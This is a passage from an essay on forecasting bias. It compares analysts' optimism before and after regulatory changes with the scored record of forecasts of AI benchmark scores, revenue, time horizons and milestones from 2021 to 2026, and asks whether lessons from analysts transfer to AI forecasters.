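### Regulation Fair Disclosure, 2000

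Comparisons between analysts cannot rule out that those with a motive to be optimistic would be optimistic without it. A new rule can remove a motive on a known date without changing the analysts. If forecasts then change most among those whose motive weakened most, the motive was probably the cause.

In October 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure barred US companies from giving important information to selected people, such as favoured analysts, before telling the public. If analysts had been gaining access by flattering companies, flattery should have stopped helping them after the rule. Ke and Yu report that Chen and Matsumoto found this in 2006. Before the rule, analysts who upgraded a company's shares subsequently became more accurate than those who downgraded them, but after it they gained no advantage. The comparison is convincing because both groups faced the same market, including the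 collapse of Internet shares that began in 2000.

A smaller reward for flattery does not guarantee better forecasts. In a 2003 paper, Frank Heflin, K. R. Subramanyam and Yuan Zhang found no reliable change in the accuracy of analysts' forecasts after the rule. Analysts had lost their private briefings, which may have offset any gain from greater honesty. Armando Gomes and two co-authors found that small companies lost analysts after the rule while large companies gained them, and that small companies then had to offer investors higher returns.

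### The Global Settlement, 2003

In 2003 ten large brokers agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle accusations that investment bankers had corrupted their research, and two more joined the settlement the following year. It required them to separate analysts from bankers, stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue and give customers independent research. Stock exchanges and the SEC tightened their rules at about the same time. Regulation AC, for example, required analysts to certify that a report reflected their personal views.

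In the clearest test, Ohad Kadan and three colleagues reported in 2009 that analysts whose bank had a relationship with a company were no longer more likely than others to issue an optimistic recommendation on it. These analysts were still reluctant to issue a pessimistic one. Optimistic recommendations became rarer overall, and share prices reacted to them more strongly. But recommendations of all kinds became less informative on the whole, partly because many brokers switched from five rating grades to three.

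The effect on earnings forecasts is harder to isolate. Armen Hovakimian and Ekkachai Saenyasiri found in 2010 that the mean upward bias fell significantly after the settlement and that the median bias almost disappeared. But the improvement was similar for all analysts, whereas a rule aimed at conflicted analysts should have changed their forecasts most. Either the wider rules of 2002 and 2003 affected all analysts, or some of the improvement came from the end of the boom.

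The upward bias that van Binsbergen and colleagues measured is an average over 1986 to 2019, so it cannot show how much the rules achieved. They also found that companies sold more new shares when forecasts of their earnings were most inflated, sometimes long before those earnings were reported. They suggest that managers knew enough to recognize the optimism and take advantage of it, without needing to arrange it.

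### Paying for research separately, 2018

European fund managers used to pay for research and trading together, through commissions taken from their clients' money. From January 2018, European Union rules known as MiFID II made them pay for research separately. Analysts would then have to produce research that fund managers were willing to buy.

The United States did not adopt the rule, so American companies can serve as a comparison group. Bingxu Fang and three co-authors matched European companies with similar American ones and found that fewer analysts covered the European companies after the change. Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota also found a fall in coverage, concentrated among large companies that already had many analysts. They found that forecasts became more accurate, both because inaccurate analysts tended to leave and because those who stayed improved.

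Only the second part of that gain reflects better forecasting by individual analysts. Average accuracy rises automatically when inaccurate analysts leave, just as the consensus forecast rises when pessimists leave. The forecasts could also have become more accurate without becoming less optimistic, by scattering less around the same bias. In 2024 Britain let fund managers go back to joint payments because it was worried about the supply of research.

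Changing the rules worked best against the most direct form of bias, the underwriter's favourable recommendation. The changes affected forecasts much less, and each reduced coverage or information.

### What AI forecasters stand to gain

AI forecasting has had no equivalent rule change, so researchers cannot easily separate motives from beliefs. They can, however, work out whether each group's interests favor high or low forecasts and compare that with the record. In the table, a high forecast is a forecast of more progress or earlier progress.

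| Group | Possible gain from a high forecast | Possible gain from a low forecast | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders raising money | Investors, recruits and attention | Less regulation, and targets that are easy to beat | Too high for distant goals, too low for the next results |
| Lab employees | More valuable shares and a more important job | Avoiding safeguards that a powerful model would require | Too high in public |
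| Critics | Few | An audience that is tired of hype | Too low |
| Academics | Grants for their own field | Safety from ridicule | Too high for their own work, too low for other people's |
| Safety advocates | Urgency, donations and political attention | Credibility if no danger appears | Too high |
| Unpaid crowds | Attention for a bold call | Attention for a bold call | None in particular |

Lab leaders face much the same pressures as the managers in Richardson and colleagues' study. Nvidia, which sells chips to the labs, beat its own revenue guidance for the quarter that ended in October 2026, as might be expected of a company that benefits from beating its targets. People make bolder claims about distant goals. In October 2016, when Tesla had just begun selling a "full self-driving" option, Elon Musk, who later founded the lab xAI, said a Tesla would be able to drive itself from Los Angeles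 to New York by the end of 2017. The trip did not happen on time.

Vague forecasts give lab leaders more room for optimism, as recommendations did for analysts. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He had not specified whose code, and that autumn he said the prediction had come true at Anthropic. Few other companies reported anything close. Amodei may have been sincere, and lab leaders do see models that nobody else can. Underwriters also had inside information, so Michaely and Womack tested for bias by comparing each broker's record on clients and non-clients. Researchers could similarly test whether lab leaders' forecasts are more accurate, or only more optimistic, for their own models than for their rivals'.

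Lab employees have similar knowledge and often own shares. They also have a reason to make low estimates, because several labs' safety policies call for stricter protections once a model reaches a stated level of ability. An employee who judges whether a model has reached that level may prefer the answer that avoids a delay. Outsiders have little evidence on whether this affects employees' judgments, and the material that Anthropic removed from METR's October 2026 assessment could hide errors in either direction.

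Critics of AI have mostly erred in the direction their interests would predict. The psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, and AI systems' time horizons have since grown from minutes to about a working week. His complaints about unreliability held up better than the title. But people with no reputation as sceptics also underestimated progress, so the direction of the critics' errors does not show that their interests caused them.

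The evidence on academics comes from other technologies and is mixed. The experts who advised *MIT Technology Review* favoured scientific advances that mostly disappointed, while energy experts, according to Ajay Gambhir, risked ridicule if they forecast rapidly falling costs.

Safety advocates have the most obvious reason to exaggerate how fast AI is advancing, but Ajeya Cotra, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, forecast too little progress for 2026. That is one person's record over less than a year. Advocates' predictions of catastrophe or of AI taking over research resemble long-term growth forecasts in that they can influence people long before anyone can check them.

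Unpaid forecasters have little reason to skew their forecasts in either direction, which makes them useful for comparison. Those in the AI Digest survey still greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, so an error of that size can occur without a motive to bias the forecast. Unpaid forecasters also lack a reason to spend hours checking their starting figures. Points on a forecasting site give them one only if the question resolves while they still care about their score, and a contest that rewards only the winner encourages extreme guesses.

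If honest forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress, someone with a motive to exaggerate may come closer to the truth. Suppose an honest forecast would be two doublings too low, and a wish to impress investors adds one and a half. The published forecast is then half a doubling too low. If honest forecasts became accurate, the same exaggeration would make the published forecast one and a half doublings too high. A good record in a period of fast progress therefore does not show that a forecaster is unbiased.

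### Who answers the survey

Selection can produce the same bias among AI researchers as among analysts. Imagine a survey sent to 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 expect some milestone within ten years and 700 do not. Those who expect the milestone find the subject more interesting, so 30% of them reply, compared with 15% of the others. The survey receives 90 replies from the first group and 105 from the second, so 46% of respondents expect the milestone, when the true figure among all the researchers is 30%.

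Nobody in this example has exaggerated or gained anything, so anonymous answers make no difference, though they would help with people who fear for their jobs or their company's share price. The same selection can happen earlier, when people choose a field, because those who expect little of AI are less likely to make a career of forecasting it.

Survey organizers can measure some of this bias by comparing people who replied at once with people who needed reminders, on the assumption that reluctant respondents resemble those who never reply. They can also reduce it by not naming the topic in the invitation, or by paying enough that people with no interest in AI take part. Paying forecasters can also get more careful answers, but the payment must not depend on what they predict.

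## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Outcomes are better evidence of how AI forecasters err than their interests and background are. Most predictions about AI are too vague or too distant to score, but since 2021 several organizations have collected precise forecasts. Enough of these have reached their resolution dates to show where people underestimated or overestimated progress.

### Two benchmarks in 2021

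In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters on the site Hypermind predicted the best scores AI would achieve on two benchmarks a year later. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Ajeya Cotra reported the results in *Language models surprised us*, published in Planned Obsolescence.

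| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The forecasters predicted a top score of 13% on the MATH benchmark, thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, and did not expect one of about 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. But the paper that reported 50% came out one day before the deadline, and the best published score until then was about 7%. If the paper had appeared two days later, the forecast would have been slightly too high.

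In mid-2022 Steinhardt forecast the MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of the forecast, meaning Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. An unbiased forecaster's outcomes should average about the 50th percentile, so these were good forecasts. Participants in Steinhardt's follow-up contest again predicted too little progress, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

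### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI outcomes that happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

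| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events that forecasters give a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one surprise proves little. Four independent surprises would be overwhelming evidence against the forecasts, but these four all depended on the same advances in language models. Even so, the chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts'.

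Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, which were 5 and 5.9 doublings too high.

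The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The experts on each subject were different people, so selection may again be the reason, with people who are enthusiastic about a technology being more likely to work on it.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula and none that it beat the trend formula.

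Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which helps such formulas. So the result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the four AI outcomes. On MATH, for example, the best published score had not moved in the year before it jumped to 50%.

The institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on these short-run questions and forecasters' views of the risks by 2100, so the scores do not yet show whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust.

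### Benchmarks and other indicators

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus, and it later analysed how they turned out (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Of the 111 questions, 69 had resolved by June 2023. For each of these, the foundation calculated the percentile at which the outcome fell in the site's combined forecast when the question closed. If the forecasts were unbiased and gave the right ranges, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

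The forecast errors differed by subject. Progress on benchmarks was faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than forecast. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but this could have been due to chance.

Errors in opposite directions had cancelled out, as with analysts who over-extrapolate. The overall result therefore depended on the mix of questions, and someone who included more benchmark questions would have concluded that Metaculus underestimates AI progress.

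The foundation's analyst doubted that the other indicators all measured AI progress. One computing question, for instance, was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations instead of training AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions had found weak signs that Metaculus forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

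The forecasts were generally poor. They did only a little better than spreading probability evenly over the whole range of answers, and they were less accurate than Metaculus forecasts usually are. Forecasts about two years ahead were no worse than those less than a year ahead. When a forecast was too high, it was often far too high, with the outcome below the forecast's 10th percentile.

### One year ahead

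The AI Digest survey for 2025 covered a period with much better data. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, mostly recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

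| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
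| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level | Low | 60% chance of "medium" | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Medium | 30% chance of "high" | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its level for models acting autonomously | Low | 65% chance of "medium" | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its level for persuasion | Medium | 40% chance of "high" | OpenAI dropped the category |
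| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The two later starting points reflect the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model, which came while the survey was open.

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exactly right, and the largest error, on Cybench, was 20 percentage points. Based on respondents' explanations, Epoch AI concluded that the Cybench error probably arose because some had not extended the existing trend and others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, since these would attract scrutiny.

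The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. It implied that the best model would fail on 12% of the tasks, but the model failed on 19%, about 1.6 times as many. The error looks small when measured in percentage points because the score was already near the ceiling. On Cybench, the best model failed on less than half as many tasks as forecast.

Forecasts for three of OpenAI's risk levels resolved, and all three levels rose. If the three were independent, the forecast probabilities implied about a 12% chance of this, so it is only weak evidence that the forecasters were too cautious. The biological and chemical category surprised them most. Many argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but OpenAI's criteria also counted giving meaningful help to people with basic training. However, OpenAI judges these levels itself and can change how it does so.

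The survey's forecast of AI companies' revenue was much too low, while its forecast of public concern was three times too high. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a top public concern. Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but they were no more accurate. Cotra, who finished third of the 421 respondents, still predicted too little progress for 2026.

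### Experts looking further ahead

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP, a panel that answers new questions about AI roughly every month. Its experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts, and it also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). LEAP pays the experts about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued answers.

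Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The error looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader of the report pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. The 2026 forecast corresponds to about two. A forecast can easily miss by three problems on such a short test, but the test's length does not explain why experts expected only five solved problems by 2030.

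*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of time horizons, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The forecasts were for horizons at 80% success, which are shorter than the usual 50% horizons because the AI system has to be more reliable. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
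|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of a year's growth, which the panel had expected to take until December, had already happened.

The experts' two answers also imply very different rates of progress. Rising from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's long-run trend. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only another 1.2 doublings, so reaching 8 hours in the middle of 2030 would mean that the doubling time had lengthened to nearly three years. Extrapolating the seven-month doubling time would have given a date of about September 2027, though the experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, such as a fall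 in investment.

In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The question defined AGI as a system that can do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a very good professional, for no more than five times the cost. If it does arrive, the median expert's central estimate was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because of the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the date by which the experts thought AGI more likely than not is roughly 2057, when the probability conditional on arrival reaches 62.5%.

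The panel had not answered that question before, so nobody can tell whether its AGI dates had moved. In mid-2025, however, it had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century and 9 a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most individuals changed their answer by less than a point.

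LEAP also asked its experts what share of the panel will choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 28% to choose "slow" and 23% "rapid". The institute at first presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected its wording after critics objected, according to the forum discussion *Introducing LEAP* (2025). In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so AI may have reached that part of the scenario nearly five years early, though real freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks. Other parts of the scenario, such as household robots that need occasional human help, could still describe 2030 fairly well.

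### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous unsolved problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, by August and September 2025, when LEAP's experts estimated how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help to solve it. Their median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). A quarter of the experts gave a chance of at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

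On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis discovered with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. By late 2026, AI had therefore done what the median expert had given only a 20% chance of happening by 2030.

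The panel's forecasts may score better than this suggests, because the question resolves when the Clay Institute reports a solution. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, tells Reynolds that the institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. A solution published in late 2026 would not qualify until late 2028. The 2027 question will therefore probably resolve "no", which would give a good score to people who gave it a low probability.

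Many panelists mentioned the two-year rule, so part of their caution was about the required wait. But a two-year wait hardly matters for the 2040 forecasts, which looked 15 years ahead, and a quarter of the experts still gave AI a chance of 30% or less. Their written reasons included the claim that such problems need deep new concepts that the current kind of AI system cannot produce. Skeptics also cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

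More optimistic panelists cited Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Mayland said this statement was the biggest influence on an unusually high forecast of 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. Skeptics had reason to discount the claim because a lab leader has an interest in making it. It was nevertheless more informative than the base rate of one solution in 25 years, although OpenAI produced a solution before Google DeepMind did, and slightly later than Hassabis had suggested.

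Metaculus users did somewhat better than the panel. In late 2025, the combined probability from 230 forecasters on isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, was 38%. The comparison is loose because that question is about whether AI will solve the next problem, regardless of when.

### Forecasts that expected too much

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contained dozens of predictions about the rest of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of progress in the scenario took about 18 months in reality.

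That figure depends on how the group averaged. Counting all 15 quantitative predictions equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The group preferred to average by category, which made its own forecasts look worse.

SWE-bench Verified was among the clearest misses. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The AI Digest forecasters also overestimated progress on this benchmark. They had reason to expect fast gains, because AI companies compete on it openly and scores on other benchmarks had climbed quickly once they passed the middle of the range. The remaining tasks turned out to be harder than that pattern implied.

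Some of the scenario's predictions were too fast, but others were close. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at almost exactly the pace implied by the group's model, although an error in a chart the group published made the predicted growth look much faster. Most of the scenario's descriptions of how people would use AI were also about right. To keep pace with the scenario, models would need an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's November update reported models finishing tasks of about one working week, so progress is probably still behind the scenario.

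Like the IEA's energy scenarios, *AI 2027* was a detailed scenario, not its authors' median forecast, so readers who took it as a central forecast expected faster progress than the authors did. By early 2026, one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median estimate of 2029 for fully automated coding.

METR's 2025 trial with software developers found a different kind of overestimate. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could do with AI tools. The developers predicted that the tools would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. Afterwards, they still believed the tools had saved them about 20%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers, who had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

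The trial tested early-2025 tools on developers working on code they already knew, where AI has the least to add, so the slowdown may not have applied to most programming even then. In 2026 METR reported on a later round in which AI seemed to save time, but the result was too uncertain to rule out no effect. By then many developers were holding back tasks from the trial that they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR considered the new estimate of time saved unreliable and likely too low.

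The developers' estimates were wrong even after they had done the work, and this matters more for forecasting than the exact size of the slowdown. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. If people can't tell whether a tool has just saved them time, such surveys are a poor starting point for predicting how fast AI will speed up research.

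### Which errors form a pattern

The record only partly fits the common summary that forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much in the real world. The Metaculus results and the forecasts of public concern and developers' speed fit it, but several other forecasts erred in the opposite direction.

| | Forecast too low | About right | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified |
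| Everything else | AI companies' revenue, olympiad gold, Millennium Prize problems, biological and chemical risk | | Public concern, research papers, developers' speed, growth in computing power |

AI companies' revenue is a real-world effect, and forecasters missed nearly half of it. A better dividing line is whether something was already growing fast when people forecast it. AI companies' revenue and AI time horizons had measured growth, which forecasters expected to slow. Public concern was flat, and nobody had a record of how much time AI saved programmers. Hydrogen and carbon capture also had no record of fast growth. The same distinction separates solar modules, whose growth forecasters underestimated, from most of the breakthroughs that *MIT Technology Review* picked. It doesn't fit every case. The published MATH score had been flat before it jumped, and AI research papers had been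 multiplying for years, yet forecasters overestimated how many there would be.

The evidence on short and long horizons is harder to interpret because forecasting errors show up sooner when a milestone arrives early than when it arrives late. If experts expect a milestone in 2030 and it arrives in 2026, their error is visible that year, but if it is going to arrive in 2034, nobody can show they were wrong until 2031. Suppose experts expect ten milestones in 2030 and one arrives each year from 2026 to 2035. Their dates are right on average to within six months. Yet at the end of 2027, only the two milestones that came early can be scored, and the experts appear to have been much too cautious.

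Some long-range forecasts can be proved wrong early only by fast progress, so early results can exaggerate how often forecasts are too slow. Examples are the LEAP forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2030 and the Millennium Prize odds. Questions that resolve on a fixed date avoid this bias because they resolve whatever happens. The olympiad gold question in the 2022 tournament resolved because AI succeeded, but removing it from the AI outcomes raises the superforecasters' average probability only from 9.7% to 12.2% and the experts' from 24.6% to 30%. So this bias doesn't explain the underestimates in that tournament, though it could explain a good part of the impression that long-range forecasts of AI are always too slow.

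The possible errors in benchmark forecasts are similarly lopsided, because the best score ever achieved can rise but can't fall. In 2021 the best score on MATH was 7% and the forecast was 13%, so the forecast could be at most 6 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Questions about new benchmarks usually look like this, because researchers tend to build benchmarks that current systems mostly fail. A forecaster who was too high as often as too low would still make the larger errors on the low side. The only benchmark that forecasters overestimated in the AI Digest survey was SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast started from a score of about 72% and could be 16 points too high but only 12 too low.

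Whether forecasters seem too cautious or too optimistic also depends on the subject. Machine-learning experts surveyed by the research group AI Impacts in 2016 expected AI to write simple sorting programs by about 2026, but it did so in 2021. The same experts were too optimistic about games and robots. Most of the later contests covered language, mathematics and code, where progress was fastest. A tournament on household robots might have suggested that forecasters overestimate progress.

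The record also contains less independent evidence than it seems to, because some of the forecasts covered the same benchmarks. Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament both included MATH and MMLU, so one burst of progress in language models accounts for many of the misses up to 2023. The forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are more informative because they come from a later period, after everyone knew about the earlier surprises. In that period, people who followed AI closely predicted benchmark scores a year ahead quite well, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. The broader LEAP panel remained too cautious, even about a measure that had grown steadily for seven years.

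## Whether the evidence on analysts applies to AI forecasts

Decades of scored forecasts show which errors analysts make. Concluding that AI forecasters make the same errors requires assuming that the two groups share habits of judgement, get comparable feedback and forecast equally well-defined quantities, and that past growth is as good a guide in one field as in the other. All four assumptions are open to challenge. The two groups' known errors also point in opposite directions, with analysts mostly overestimating long-run growth and AI forecasters mostly underestimating progress.

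### One habit, two errors

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) includes a question that most people get wrong. Julie, who is about to graduate, could read fluently at age four. What is her grade average? People tend to name an average as impressive as the early reading, although the two are only weakly related. An analyst who sees impressive results and forecasts equally impressive growth makes the same mistake. Expertise gives limited protection. In an early experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes badly when they relied on intuition, ignoring rules they certainly knew.

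If AI forecasters shared this habit, impressive new models should have led them to expect too much. But a single habit can produce errors in both directions if forecasters assume that the same moderate share of unusual growth will last, whatever they are forecasting. Someone who always expects half of it to last would forecast 25% annual growth for a company whose earnings have grown 40% a year when the average is 10%. If the company's growth falls back to the average, the forecast after three years is nearly 1.5 times actual earnings. For a technology that quadruples every year when comparable ones double, the same person would forecast growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If the technology keeps quadrupling, the forecast is 1.5 doublings too low after three years.

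Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes doing almost exactly this. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. As a LEAP panelist, Todd predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon also lay between two trends, and the analysts who expected Nvidia's revenue to grow 44% assumed a persistence of about 0.4.

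Forecasting something between two trends may not have been a mistake, though. Someone who thinks the two equally likely will do that and be wrong whichever trend holds. It would be a bias if people kept doing it after the evidence had favoured one trend. The laboratory experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues also count against the idea that people assume a fixed, moderate persistence, because participants judged persistence roughly correctly when every change was permanent. AI forecasters probably share analysts' mental habits, since almost everyone who has taken part in such experiments does, but that doesn't show which habit dominates.

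### What practice can teach

Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were good. They agreed that skill develops under two conditions: the environment has regularities that link what a person can see to what happens next, and the person gets enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders have both, but stock pickers lack the first because any public information that predicted a share's performance would already be reflected in its price.

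An analyst who forecasts quarterly earnings for 15 companies sees 60 results a year, while a researcher who predicted in 2023 that machines would do every task by 2047 may wait 24 years for one. On this view, studying analysts, who get rapid feedback, teaches us little about people who get almost none.

Forecasts of human-level AI are better compared with analysts' long-term growth forecasts. These take up to five years to check, so an analyst with a ten-year career sees only two rounds that don't overlap. Analysts can also learn little from the results, because runs of fast earnings growth are about as common as chance would produce. Their worst errors therefore occur where feedback is slow, which is a reason to expect large errors in forecasts of human-level AI, but not to expect those forecasts to overestimate progress. Even frequent feedback doesn't guarantee good forecasts when employers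 reward optimism.

AI forecasters can practise on quantities that resolve sooner, such as benchmark scores, which have had fairly regular trends. Todd reports learning from them, for example, to treat a rise in a score from 2% to 4% as the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd's forecasts improved after the end of 2025. This is one person's account, but the improvement is what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

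Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. A forecaster could become good at predicting next year's benchmark scores and remain poor at dating human-level AI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines soon predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than people who expected such machines later.

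AI researchers got a lot of feedback on their forecasts between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, which repeated many questions from a survey the year before. For the 32 tasks that were identical in both surveys, the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though they moved later for 11 of the tasks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023 they expected it in 2025, although AI could arguably do it already.

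The same researchers' forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. That shortened the expected wait by about a third, while the wait for the typical task, usually less than ten years, fell by perhaps a tenth. Researchers have found that analysts similarly revise near forecasts too little and distant ones a great deal. The resemblance is only suggestive until the outcome is known, since the distant revision may still have been right, and AI progress since then has made 2047 look more plausible than 2060.

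### Old predictions of human-level AI

The field has a long record of failed forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 published predictions of that date. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both most often put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Kahneman and Klein cite a similar result from Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range forecasts.

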